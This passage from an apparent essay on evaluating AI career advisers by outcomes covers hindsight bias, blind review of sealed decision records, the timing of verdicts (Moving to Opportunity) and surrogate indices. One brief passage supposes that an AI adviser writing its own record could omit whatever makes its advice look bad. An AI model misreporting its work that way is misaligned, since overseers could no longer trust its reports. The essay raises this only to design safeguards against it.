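Baron and Hershey could call their effect a bias because they gave participants everything the decision-maker knew. Reviewers of real decisions rarely have that much information. Hershey and Baron later argued in *Judgment by outcomes* (1992) that a result is a valid, though imperfect, sign of a decision's quality if the decision-maker knew, or should have known, more than the judge does.

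In *Finding Error*, the legal scholar Sanchirico (2003) applies this to the courts. He argues that it is rational to use the result when the person who made the decision may have been able to know the odds and now cannot or will not fully reveal what they knew. A company that had seen worrying test results has a strong reason to keep quiet about them, and an accident makes it more likely that such results existed. Sanchirico accepts that hindsight bias is real, but thinks some experiments overstate it by counting this reasonable inference as part of the bias.

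The strength of the inference depends on how much more often good decisions succeed than bad ones. In the invented figures at the start of this section, good advice succeeds 70% of the time and bad advice 50%. A reviewer who initially thinks the advice is equally likely to be good or bad should raise the probability that it was good from 50% to 58% if it turns out well (0.70/(0.70 + 0.50)), and lower it to 37.5% if it turns out badly (0.30/(0.30 + 0.50)).

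A result should have even less effect on someone who has already studied the decision closely. If a reviewer is 90% sure from the transcript that the advice was good, a bad result should lower that only to 84%, assuming the 70% and 50% figures still apply. If the reviewer knows everything the adviser knew, the result should not change the verdict at all.

Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, objected that Hershey and Baron's argument was a probabilistic version of a well-known fallacy: "If it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained." The argument does fail as proof, since someone may have washed the street. But a wet street still makes rain more likely if streets are wet more often after rain than otherwise, and the calculation above gives the size of that increase.

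Sanchirico's conditions may often hold for an AI adviser. A developer can store everything the adviser read and wrote in a conversation, but cannot store everything it learned in training in a form people can read. The adviser may have learned a pattern from thousands of accounts of people changing jobs and be unable to explain it. A reviewer who finds the advice to the accountant rash could be right, or could be missing that pattern. Silver and Sutton's worry about human prejudgement applies here.

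One good result is only weak evidence that an adviser has good judgment, but a run of them is much stronger evidence. Suppose reviewers think an adviser is equally likely to be good, with a 70% success rate, or bad, with a 50% success rate. Ten independent successes in a row would make the adviser 97% likely to be good. Seven successes and three failures, the average result for a good adviser, would make it only about 69% likely.

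A result can also improve the next decision without showing that the last one was bad. Suppose the city in the flood study thought the yearly chance of a flood was either 2% or 14%, and considered the two equally likely. Its estimate was therefore 8%, below the 10% at which an operator was worth the cost. After a flood in the first winter, the higher figure becomes seven times as likely as the lower one, and the estimate for the next winter rises to 12.5%. The city should now hire an operator, even though it was right not to hire one before the flood. Similarly, a developer can correct an AI adviser's estimate of how often new firms fail without rating its reasoning any lower.

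### How many cases it takes

With enough cases, luck averages out and a developer can compare two advisers by their success rates. To compare true rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of cases each adviser needs is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Using 1.96 means that two equally good advisers appear to differ only 5% of the time (5% significance). Using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power).

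| Success rates compared | Cases needed per adviser |
|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | about 90 |
| 70% and 65% | about 1,370 |
| 70% and 69% | about 33,000 |

The number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples it. A human careers counsellor with 200 clients a year would need almost seven years to collect 1,370 cases. A popular AI adviser might collect them in an afternoon, though its developer would still have to wait for the outcomes. Rare catastrophes require far more cases, as the previous section explained.

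The formula assumes that the cases are independent and that the two advisers see similar users. The developer can make the two groups of users similar by assigning them at random. If one adviser mostly sees people with savings and the other mostly sees people in debt, a larger sample will only measure that difference more precisely.

Even a perfect comparison of success rates measures only the adviser's overall performance. To fix anything, the developer needs to know which of the 30% of failures came from bad advice, and someone has to read individual cases to find out.

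### Telling reviewers to ignore the result

Asking reviewers to ignore the outcome is the simplest way to guard against hindsight, but it mostly fails. Kamin and Rachlinski reviewed earlier attempts to reduce the bias and found that it did not help to urge people to try harder, make the task matter to them personally, pay them for unbiased answers or warn them about the bias. In some studies, restructuring the task or having people think through other ways events could have gone reduced the bias, but nothing removed it.

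The researchers also tested whether an instruction could reduce hindsight bias. In one version of the flood trial, the judge told participants about the effects of hindsight and asked them to consider other possible outcomes, as the city had to do at the time. Their verdicts did not differ significantly from those of participants who had not heard the instruction. With 76 people in three groups, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but probably not a large one.

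People who agree that the outcome is irrelevant can still be swayed by it. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students afterward whether they should have considered the outcome. Seven said no, but those seven had rated successful decisions higher. In the replication by Aiyer and colleagues, only 44 people said the outcome should not count, and they rated the decision at 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure.

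Most of the other participants in the replication thought the outcome should count, so a reviewer asked to "rate this decision" may reasonably think the result is part of the question. A developer should at least ask reviewers separately how things turned out and how good the choice was given what the adviser could have known. Aiyer and colleagues also cite work in which outcome bias fell when raters' attention was drawn to the decision-maker's intentions before they gave a rating. Both steps are easy, but neither is likely to remove the bias, so it is safer for some reviewers never to learn the result.

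### The sealed record and the blind review

A reviewer can judge a decision without its result only if someone recorded the decision before the result was known. For each piece of advice that it may later review, the developer should store:

- the options the adviser considered, including those it rejected;
- the evidence it had, including the full conversation and any documents it consulted;
- its probabilities for specific results by specific dates, such as a 60% chance that the accountant will still be at the firm after a year;
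- what the user said mattered to her, and how much;
- which version of the model gave the advice.

The developer then has to seal the record so that nobody can change it later without being detected. One way is to compute a cryptographic hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and give the hash to an outside party. Software should copy the evidence into the record automatically, because an adviser that writes its own account of what it knew can leave out anything that would make its advice look bad.

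Once the result is known, the developer randomly divides reviewers into two groups. The blind group sees only the sealed record, while the informed group also sees the result. Both rate how good the advice was, given what the adviser knew or could have found out by asking. The rating covers what the adviser could have asked because it should not escape criticism by failing to ask an obvious question. If it never asked how many customers the firm had, a blind reviewer can notice that as easily as an informed one.

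Comparing the two groups over many cases gives an estimate of how much knowing the result influenced the ratings. Suppose that, on a ten-point scale, the blind group gives an average of 6.4 to advice that turned out well and 6.0 to advice that turned out badly. The blind reviewers did not know the results, so the 0.4 difference reflects something in the records, presumably the quality of the advice. If the informed group gives averages of 7.5 and 4.5, a difference of 3.0, then knowing the result added 2.6 points to the difference.

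Some of those 2.6 points may reflect fair inferences about things the adviser knew but the record omits. The developer can test this by asking informed reviewers what the result revealed, then checking their answer against new cases. Suppose they say the adviser underrates the danger of a firm with few customers. If they are right, its recorded probabilities for such firms should be too optimistic across the new cases. If those probabilities prove accurate, the reviewers were probably reacting to one unlucky case.

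The same check works when blind reviewers condemn advice that turned out well. If the adviser gave the accountant a 70% chance of being glad she moved and the reviewers gave her 40%, her case alone can't show which estimate was better. Several hundred cases with the same disagreement can. About 70% of those users will be glad if the adviser knows something the reviewers don't, and about 40% if it was lucky with the accountant.

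Blinding can fail if reviewers can infer the outcome from the fact that a case is under review. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to hold a separate trial on negligence, with a jury that is not told about the accident. The jury would probably guess that one had happened, they note, because cities are seldom sued over floods that did not occur. Reviewers of AI advice will also guess that the outcome was bad if they see only complaints. Baron and Hershey point out that governments do not usually set up inquiries into policies that turned out well. A developer should therefore choose cases for review at random, before the results arrive, so that successes are reviewed too.

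Language models can make blind review easier. A developer can give one copy of a model the record alone and another copy the record with its result, and neither copy will have access to what the other was given. The developer can also measure the model's outcome bias, much as Baron and Hershey did with students, by giving further copies the same record with an invented good or bad ending. The real result must not be in the model's training data.

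A model that isn't shown the outcome may still judge the wrong thing. Atkinson (2026), in *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, tested AI advice on whether to intervene with 800 Open University students, comparing it with his own rule, which used each student's final result. Eight weeks into the course, the rule recommended no intervention for 70% of the students, but GPT-4o, a model from 2024, recommended intervening with 73%. Language models acting as judges tended to reward fluent advice to intervene, and ranked systems by the quality of their writing rather than their decisions.

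Atkinson was testing his employer's approach against its rivals. His rule also has a weakness like the one in the drug example. A student who looked likely to fail at week eight but later passed may be counted as not having needed help, even if offering it was sensible at the time. But simpler models trained on the rule's labels could reproduce most of them from early data alone, so GPT-4o's extra interventions were probably not just reasonable precautions that proved unnecessary.

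The accountant can't be a blind reviewer, because she has lived through the result, and her memory of what she expected is unreliable. In another study that Fischhoff describes, people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Up to six months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had happened. So the adviser should ask her, on the day she decides, how likely she thinks she is to be glad of the decision in one year and in ten, and put her answers in the sealed record.

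## Choosing the date of the verdict

The accountant judged the advice bad after one year and good after ten, and both verdicts were right given the facts at the time. If a developer scores the adviser on the accountant's verdict, the score depends on which date the developer chooses.

### Why the same advice passes at one date and fails at another

Suppose the AI adviser tells another user to retrain as an electrician. The course costs him £40,000 in fees and lost pay in the first year. In the second year he earns £8,000 more than he would have in his old job. Whether he recovers the £40,000 depends on how long the gain lasts.

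| End of year | Total so far if the gain lasts | Total so far if the gain shrinks by a fifth each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −£40,000 | −£40,000 |
| 2 | −£32,000 | −£32,000 |
| 3 | −£24,000 | −£25,600 |
| 6 | £0 | −£13,100 |
| 10 | +£32,000 | −£5,400 |

If the gain lasts, the advice looks bad for five years and good from the seventh on. If it shrinks, the yearly gains never add up to more than £40,000, so the course never pays for itself. The two cases are identical at the end of the second year, so even a perfectly accurate measurement then could not distinguish them.

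The answer also depends on whether the judge looks at the user's current position or adds up everything since the decision. A judge who looks only at current pay would approve of the course from the second year in both cases, including the one where it loses money overall.

Waiting longer reveals more of the advice's effect, but it also gives other causes more time to affect the outcome. After ten years, the electrician's pay reflects a recession, a bad back and family contacts in the building trade as well as the advice. Suppose some advice raises pay by £2,000 a year, and the pay of otherwise similar users has a standard deviation of £5,000 after one year and £15,000 after ten. By the standards used earlier (5% significance and 80% power), a developer would need about 100 users in each group to detect the gain after one year and about 880 after ten. If half the gain has faded by year ten,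 the developer would need about 3,500 in each group.

### Moving to Opportunity

The verdict on Moving to Opportunity, an American housing experiment, changed over almost two decades. Between 1994 and 1998, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) enrolled 4,604 low-income families with children, all living in public or subsidized housing in very poor neighborhoods of Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. A lottery divided them into three groups. One group got help with moving and a voucher towards private rent, which for the first year they could use only in areas with a poverty rate below 10%. Another got an ordinary voucher they could use anywhere. The control group got no voucher but could stay where they were. One of HUD's main aims was to find out whether moving would raise people's earnings.

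The drawbacks appeared first. HUD's *The Moving to Opportunity for Fair Housing Demonstration Program Final Impacts Evaluation* (2011) reports that adults in both voucher groups were less likely than the control group to have a job in the first two years, possibly because they had trouble finding work or childcare in a new place. Their employment then recovered.

Researchers did an interim evaluation four to seven years after the lottery. Adults offered vouchers felt safer, and those offered the restricted voucher had better mental health. But their jobs were no better, and neither were their children's test scores. Boys in the restricted-voucher group were more likely than boys in the control group to engage in risky behavior. HUD says the overall results disappointed many researchers and policymakers.

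The final evaluation, after 10 to 15 years, found further health benefits. Blood tests showed diabetes in 20.4% of the control group, and the rate was 5.2 percentage points lower among adults offered the restricted voucher. The evaluation still found few detectable effects on work and income for adults, teenagers or children who had grown up. The gap in neighbourhood poverty between the groups had also narrowed. At the interim date, families offered the restricted voucher lived in areas with an average poverty rate of 30%, against 40% for the control group. By the final evaluation the averages were 27% and 31%, largely because some control families had moved out of very poor areas and some voucher families had moved back towards them.

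Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, then linked the families to federal tax records up to 2012. They separated children who were under 13 at the time of the lottery from those who were 13 to 18. In their mid-twenties, the younger children whose families were offered the restricted voucher earned $1,624 a year more than the control group's average of $11,270. Only 48% of these families used the voucher, so the estimated gain for children whose families used it was about twice as large, at $3,477 a year, or 31%. The younger children were also more likely to go to college, and the girls were less likely to become single mothers.

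The older children did not benefit. Those whose families were offered the restricted voucher earned an estimated $967 a year less than those whose families were not, though this could be chance, and fewer of them went to college. Chetty and colleagues suggest that moving to a very different neighborhood disrupts a child's life, and that each year spent in a better place then makes up for some of the disruption. The younger group had almost ten years of childhood left in which to benefit, and the older group had about three. The experiment cannot prove this explanation, because children who moved younger always had more years left. The adults' earnings showed no gain even in the later data.

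### What an early stop would have concluded

An evaluator who stopped after two years would have concluded that the vouchers made people lose their jobs, while one who stopped after five or ten would have concluded that moving made people safer and healthier but did little to reduce poverty. The later conclusion was close to the accepted view for years. In Third Way's *Moving to Opportunity*, one of the researchers wrote that the experiment cast doubt on the idea that living in concentrated poverty lowers people's earnings and schooling. On that evidence, a government that wanted to raise incomes would have had good reason to spend its money on something else.

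The earlier evaluations were not careless. Chetty and colleagues could reproduce their results from the tax data by imposing the same limits:

- When they measured the younger children's earnings between the ages of 16 and 21, the restricted voucher had no effect (an estimated loss of $31 a year). The gain appeared only as the children finished their education and started work, and it grew through their twenties.
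- When they used only data from 2008, the estimated gain for the younger children was $1,841 a year, slightly more than the final figure. But it rested on 552 observations instead of 8,420, and was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.
- When they combined children of all ages, the younger children's gains and the older children's losses mostly cancelled out, leaving an estimate of $303 that could also be chance.

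Waiting therefore helped, because the effect grew and more of the children became old enough to show it. But waiting alone would not have been enough, because someone also had to think of separating the children by age.

Researchers who keep returning to the same experiment, with new dates and new ways of dividing people up, will eventually find an effect by luck. Chetty and colleagues had a good answer to this concern. They had predicted larger gains for younger children from a separate study of more than five million families that moved. They also reshuffled the lottery results 5,000 times and looked for equally strong effects in any of 12 subgroups. Fewer than 1% of the reshuffles produced any.

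Later studies of other housing programmes found similar gains for children. Chyn, Collinson and Sandler (2023) found that an older programme, which helped Black families in Chicago move to mostly white neighborhoods, raised the children's lifetime earnings, employment and wealth. *Creating High-Opportunity Neighborhoods* (Chetty, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) examines public housing that the government rebuilt. The adults living there had no gain in income, but the Georgia Municipal Association's *Study neighborhood revitalization can break poverty cycle* reports that the children earned 16% more at age 30.

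Even the 2016 verdict was partly a forecast. Chetty and colleagues estimate that moving a young child out of public housing raises lifetime earnings by about $302,000. That estimate assumes the 31% gain lasts for a whole career, but their measurements stop in the participants' late twenties.

### How far anyone has followed the users of AI

Nobody has followed the users of AI systems for nearly that long. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so its first users have had it for about four years, and the published studies cover much less time.

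In the British trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people talked to GPT-4o about either a personal problem or their hobbies, and the last measurement came two to three weeks later. Straight after the chat, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. A developer would have concluded that the advice did harm if they had measured only at the end of the chat, and that it did nothing if they had measured only at the follow-up. About 75% of those given personal advice reported following it, and more than 60% did so even when the stakes were high. High-stakes advice probably takes the longest to show its results, so a follow-up after three weeks is least informative about the cases that matter most.

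Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a language model's internal activity to make versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The warm versions improved people's mood during the conversations, though this benefit shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and contact with others). But people who used them became sadder when conversations ended, and more interested in having an AI companion in future.

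After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because the warm versions had become less engaging and the cold ones more so. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the lead would have disappeared between two and three weeks after the study ended, but nobody knows whether it did. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on preferences from single interactions, when the warm versions have their largest advantage.

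An AI system designed for well-being may do better. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave students an AI well-being app for six weeks. They found small improvements in mood, loneliness and resilience compared with students on a waiting list. The advantage in positive mood was larger at week six than at week four, so ending the study at week four would have understated it. Three of the six authors have ties to the company that makes the app, and the study cannot show whether the gains lasted beyond the term.

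The longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. People who were still using the chatbots heavily and personally at the second survey tended to have lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with other people. But the study was not a randomised trial, and the second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being all at once, so the link may instead exist because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

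Only 439 people, or 37%, answered the second survey. Most of the others had left the recruitment website and could not be contacted. Those who returned had reported lower well-being and less intense chatbot use at the start than those who did not. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure, but adjustment cannot show what happened to the 743 people who did not return.

A late verdict therefore needs preparation at the start. HUD tracked its families so thoroughly that about 90% of the adults it looked for answered a survey 10 to 15 years later. Chetty and colleagues used tax data instead of a survey, and could find over 99% of the children whose social security numbers had been recorded. A developer that wants to know in ten years how its career advice turned out should ask users now for permission to contact them or to look at their earnings records.

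### One date, several dates or a running verdict

The simplest rule is to pick one date in advance. It is easy to explain, and it stops the developer from choosing the date that makes its product look best after seeing the results. But any single date favours options whose benefits come before it. If outcomes are judged after one year, retraining as an electrician will look worse than staying in the same job, and a developer that rewards its AI adviser on those outcomes will train it not to recommend retraining.

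The opposite approach is a running verdict, which the developer updates whenever new results arrive. This catches harm soonest, but each look at the data is another chance to be misled by luck. If a developer tests for a difference at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points as results accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Testing at the 1% level each time keeps the overall chance below 5%, but the developer then needs more cases to detect a real difference.

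A running verdict can also confuse the effects of time with differences between model versions. The users with ten years of results took advice from the oldest model. If they are doing better than recent users, the benefits may take years to arrive, or the old model may have given better advice.

Several dates set in advance avoid most of these problems, as long as the developer also decides beforehand what to measure at each date and what may follow from it. For the career adviser, the schedule might be:

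- **Three months:** whether the user acted on the advice, and whether they are in serious trouble. The developer may withdraw the advice because of harm, but not because benefits have yet to appear.
- **One year:** income, savings and stress, compared with the forecasts in the sealed record.
- **Four years:** pay and satisfaction, now that most new firms have either failed or found customers and most retrained users have settled into their work.
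- **Ten years:** whether the gains have lasted, and whether users are glad they made the choice.

The dates should depend on how the advice is supposed to work. The younger children in Moving to Opportunity were eight years old on average at the time of the lottery, so they would typically not turn 24 for another sixteen years. Anyone could have worked out in 1994 that an evaluation after 10 to 15 years would be too early to judge their adult earnings. The same evaluation was late enough to judge their parents' health, so one decision can need a different date for each of its effects.

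When the right date is far off, a developer may be able to predict late results from early ones, as the next section discusses.

### What happens while everyone waits

The drawback of waiting for evidence is that people keep making decisions in the meantime. The delay, k, represented this drawback in the regret bound for low-stakes decisions. One can also weigh it against the value of better evidence.

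Suppose a developer has two rules for advising people who want to change careers and does not know which is better. It gives each rule to half its users until it decides, then gives everyone the rule that seems better. It would choose the better rule 60% of the time after one year of evidence, 80% after three and 95% after ten. The table gives the expected loss, measured in years of giving every user the worse advice. For example, if the developer decides after three years and the question matters for twenty, half the users get the worse rule for three years (1.5), and there is a 20% chance that everyone gets it for the other seventeen (3.4), for a total of 4.9.

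| When the developer decides | Question matters for 10 years | For 20 years | For 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 4.1 | 8.1 | 16.1 |
| After 3 years | 2.9 | 4.9 | 8.9 |
| After 10 years | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| After 1 year, with reviews after 3 and 10 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

The best single date depends on how long the verdict will stay useful. Three years is best if it will stay useful for ten or twenty years, and ten years if it will stay useful for forty. This is a problem for AI, because a verdict on a particular model may be useless within a year, once a newer model has replaced it. A verdict on a kind of advice, such as leaving a secure job for a firm with two customers, should stay useful longer.

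Deciding early and then reviewing the decision works better than relying on any one date in the table. It works only if the developer can switch rules easily and keeps following the original users, because everyone who joins after the first year gets the same rule. It also doesn't help users who have already taken bad advice they cannot undo.

### Whether any date is late enough

Some philosophers argue that no date would be late enough. In a paper published in 2000, James Lenman imagined a bandit in what is now southern Germany who, around 100 BC, spares the life of a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Hitler. A judge who looked a year or a thousand years later would have praised the bandit's mercy and missed what was by far its largest consequence.

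Lenman argues that this is the normal situation. Almost anything that affects who has children, with whom and when will change which people exist, and those people will have children of their own. Moving to Opportunity probably changed who was born. Chetty and colleagues found that the restricted voucher made the younger children more likely to be married in early adulthood, and people who grow up in a different neighborhood meet different partners. In the long run, the people born as a result could have effects much larger than $3,477 a year, and nobody can say whether those effects will be good or bad, a difficulty known as the problem of cluelessness.

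One reply is that effects fade, and some do, as the narrowing gap in neighborhood poverty shows. But Lenman argues that a change in who is born doesn't fade, because it also changes who is born in every later generation.

A better reply is that unknown distant effects cancel out in expectation. The bandit had no more reason to expect a tyrant among the woman's descendants than someone who stopped one. Hilary Greaves defended this reply in 2016 for cases of "simple cluelessness", where each possible distant harm from an action is matched by an equally plausible distant benefit. The foreseeable effects can then decide the matter. Lenman had objected that these effects would give only a very weak reason to act, since they are a tiny part of everything at stake.

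The reply concerns expected effects, but the actual effects of one decision may not cancel. This gives someone judging by outcomes a reason to stop counting effects after some date. Suppose a piece of advice does 1 unit of good within ten years, and its effects over the following centuries are equally likely to be 1,000 units of good or of harm. A judge who could wait for the full result would call the advice good half the time and bad half the time, and would learn almost nothing about the adviser. A verdict at ten years is more informative because it excludes the later effects.

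Greaves thinks the reply fails in cases of complex cluelessness, where people have real but conflicting reasons to expect distant effects in particular directions. Her main example is giving to charities that save lives cheaply. Saving lives may change the size of the future population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nobody can assume that they balance.

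Choosing when to judge an AI's advice may be harder when the advice pulls fifty million people in the same direction than when it goes to one accountant. An adviser that made many people bolder about leaving secure jobs might produce more new firms, or more families without savings in the next recession. It might also leave people less practised at making such choices themselves. A developer can set dates to check for each of these effects, but not for effects nobody has thought of.

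## Using early measurements to stand in for late outcomes

Cancer researchers who cannot wait to see how long patients live often check whether a drug shrinks tumours. Statisticians call this kind of early measurement a surrogate. A developer could likewise use what happens to people in the first year after they take an AI's career advice to predict how they will be doing after ten years.

Early measurements often conflict. A new version of the career adviser might leave users happier at work after a year but earning less, and the developer then needs to know how much weight to give each result when predicting how users will fare in the tenth year. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, propose estimating those weights from old data.

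### How the surrogate index works

The method has four steps:

1. The developer finds people whose early measurements and late outcomes are both on record, such as members of a survey that followed workers for ten years. They need not have used the adviser.
2. From these records, the developer fits a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early measurements and from background facts such as age. This prediction is the surrogate index.
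3. The developer runs a new experiment, giving users the old or new version of the adviser at random, and takes the same early measurements.
4. The developer calculates the index for every user in the experiment and compares the averages of the two groups.

In symbols, let Y be the late outcome, S the early measurements and X the background facts. The index is the average late outcome in the old data among people with the same S and X:

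μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

In a randomised experiment, the estimated late effect is the average of μ(S, X) among users of the new version minus its average among users of the old one.

If the formula is linear, the predicted late effect is the sum of the early effects, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose the late outcome is satisfaction with work after ten years, on a 100-point scale. In the old data, each extra point of satisfaction after one year is associated with 0.4 extra points after ten, and each extra £1,000 of first-year pay is associated with 0.5 extra points. If the new version raises first-year satisfaction by 5 points and lowers pay by £2,000, the predicted late effect is (0.4 × 5) − (0.5 × 2), a gain of 1 point.

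Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In a randomised trial in Riverside, the programme raised the average employment rate over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the later Riverside results and tried to predict them with an index built from data on 13,725 people at three other sites.

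| Riverside data used | Estimate if the average effect so far continues | Estimate from the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After three months, the index was much too low. After 18 months, it was close to the true figure, while the simple estimate was almost twice as high because the programme's early effect later faded. The estimates changed little after that, but nobody could have been sure in 1990 that 18 months would be enough.

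This was easier than predicting the tenth year from the first, because the outcome was average employment over all nine years, and the first 18 months were a sixth of that period.

### Three assumptions, and how an AI adviser could break them

The method first requires that nothing else explains the difference between the two groups in the experiment. Random assignment ensures this. If users instead chose between a bold and a cautious adviser, ambitious people might choose the bold one, and they might have earned more with either adviser.

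The second assumption, called surrogacy, is that the early measurements capture the whole effect. Once the developer knows a user's S and X, knowing which version the user had must not help predict Y. Suppose the new version persuades people to stay in touch with old colleagues, and one of those colleagues offers them a job in year six. First-year pay and satisfaction would not reflect this benefit. The missed effect can also be harmful. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* gives the example of a cancer treatment that acts on the surrogate but also has a long-term risk of lethal toxicity.

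Surrogacy is especially doubtful when people keep using the adviser. Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments*, show that in this case a surrogate index captures only the effect of use up to the date of the early measurement. If that measurement is taken after one year and a user consults the adviser for ten, the index leaves out the effect of the other nine years.

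The third assumption, comparability, is that the old relation between early and late results still holds. Anyone predicting ten-year outcomes has to learn from people who made their choices at least ten years ago. In 2016, a good first year at a small accounting firm may have been a reliable sign of a good career, but it may be a much weaker sign now that AI can do more of the work.

Athey and colleagues prove that the method's data cannot be used to tell whether these assumptions are false, because the new experiment lacks late outcomes and the old data lack the treatment. They could test the assumptions in GAIN only because they had the later results. The comparability assumption failed even with 18 months of data, although the estimate was close. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same data were consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

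In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) found signs that both surrogacy and comparability fail in 196 experiments at DoorDash, a food delivery company. They suggest finding finished experiments whose early effects resemble those of the new one, and using how those effects developed to predict the new experiment's later effects. In their data, this method predicted effects on day 55 from the first 20 days better than surrogate methods did. But it requires many finished long experiments, and no developer has that many for ten-year career outcomes.

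### When the early sign points the wrong way

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that regulators approved because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which were associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

A treatment can make the late outcome worse even when it improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the late outcome. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*.

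This can happen when the treatment helps people who hardly need it and harms people who do. Suppose 1,000 people use a new version of the career adviser. Half have savings and will probably find good work eventually, so a bad first year matters little to them. For the other half, a bad first year often means taking whatever job comes next.

| | 500 users with savings | 500 users without savings | All 1,000 |
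|---|---|---|---|
| Change in satisfaction after one year | +10 points | −2 points | +4 points |
| Change in the chance of good work after ten years, per point of satisfaction | +0.1 percentage points | +2 percentage points | +1.05 percentage points |
| Change in the number with good work after ten years | +5 | −20 | −15 |

More satisfaction is good for everyone in this example, and the new version raises average satisfaction. A developer using the average figures would predict 42 more people in good work (1,000 × 4 × 1.05%), but the number would fall by 15. If the developer had recorded savings, it could have calculated the index separately for each group and got the right answer. It could not have done this if the important difference was something it had never asked about, such as whether the user's parents would help with the rent.

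Hidden differences between people can also make an index overstate a benefit without reversing its sign. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) gives the example of a streaming service. People with more free time watch more now and are also more likely to keep subscribing, so old data exaggerate how much extra viewing would help retain subscribers. Career data may have the same problem. Energetic people may enjoy their first year more and also do better over ten years, so the data could overstate the long-term benefit of advice that makes the first year more pleasant without making anyone more energetic.

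Bibaut and colleagues use past randomised experiments to deal with this. Random assignment changed people's early viewing without changing their free time, so the later results show the effect of the extra viewing itself. For researchers who have no such experiments, Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, offer a method that uses two indirect signs of the hidden factor, such as a test taken before job training and a survey of people's confidence afterwards. On data from Job Corps, an American training programme, their estimates closely matched the experimental results where the ordinary index was biased. They still have to assume that the whole effect passes through the early measurements.

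Random error in the measurements usually makes the estimated effect too small. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (Lal, Imbens and Hull, 2026) considers k equally noisy measurements of one hidden state, such as how well a new job suits someone. The estimated effect is kσ²/(kσ² + ν²) times the true effect, where σ² is the variance of the hidden state and ν² is the variance of the noise. If the two variances are equal, one survey question recovers half of the effect and nine recover 90%. This assumes the errors are independent, so nine questions answered in the same bad mood would recover less than 90%.

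### What online platforms have found

Online platforms have extensive experience with this problem because they run thousands of short experiments and care about results months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The standard problem was to use a week of data to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm would affect the number of daily users after six months. Sigerson and colleagues note that companies may face a similar problem when they change a chatbot's model or instructions.

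Most participants thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early value of the outcome itself. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence. It compared the conclusions of Netflix experiments based on a 14-day surrogate index with those based on the full 63 days of data, and the two agreed about 95% of the time.

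That figure overstates how well the index works. About 79% of the two-month results showed no significant effect, so always predicting "no significant effect" would have been right that often. The index identified only 65% of the changes that Netflix would have launched on the two-month data, and the two-month data supported 79% of the changes the index favoured. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days.

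The Netflix researchers still think the trade-off is worthwhile. A company that finds only 65% of the good changes needs about 53% more tests to find the same number, but two-week tests could let it run up to four times as many tests. In their data, the index never favoured a change that turned out to be significantly harmful at two months. This reasoning suits a company choosing among small changes to its recommendations, where missing a good one does little harm.

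Sigerson and colleagues found that reversals cluster in three kinds of change: those affecting the quality or relevance of content, aggressive attempts to make money from players of online games, and some pricing experiments. Several of the quality cases follow a similar pattern:

- Facebook gave a random group of users fewer content-quality rules, mainly by switching off those against clickbait and pages built to carry adverts. After a month these users were more active by most measures, and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than other users.
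- Facebook sent another group only the most relevant notifications. They spent less time on the site at first, but more than the comparison group after a year.
- YouTube demoted "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of the comparison group.

People respond to clickbait immediately but take longer to learn that a site is wasting their time. Advice seems closer to these cases than to most changes at Netflix, since an exciting recommendation appeals to people right away but they learn only slowly how good it was. The Netflix study stopped at 63 days, so it could easily have missed a reversal like the first one.

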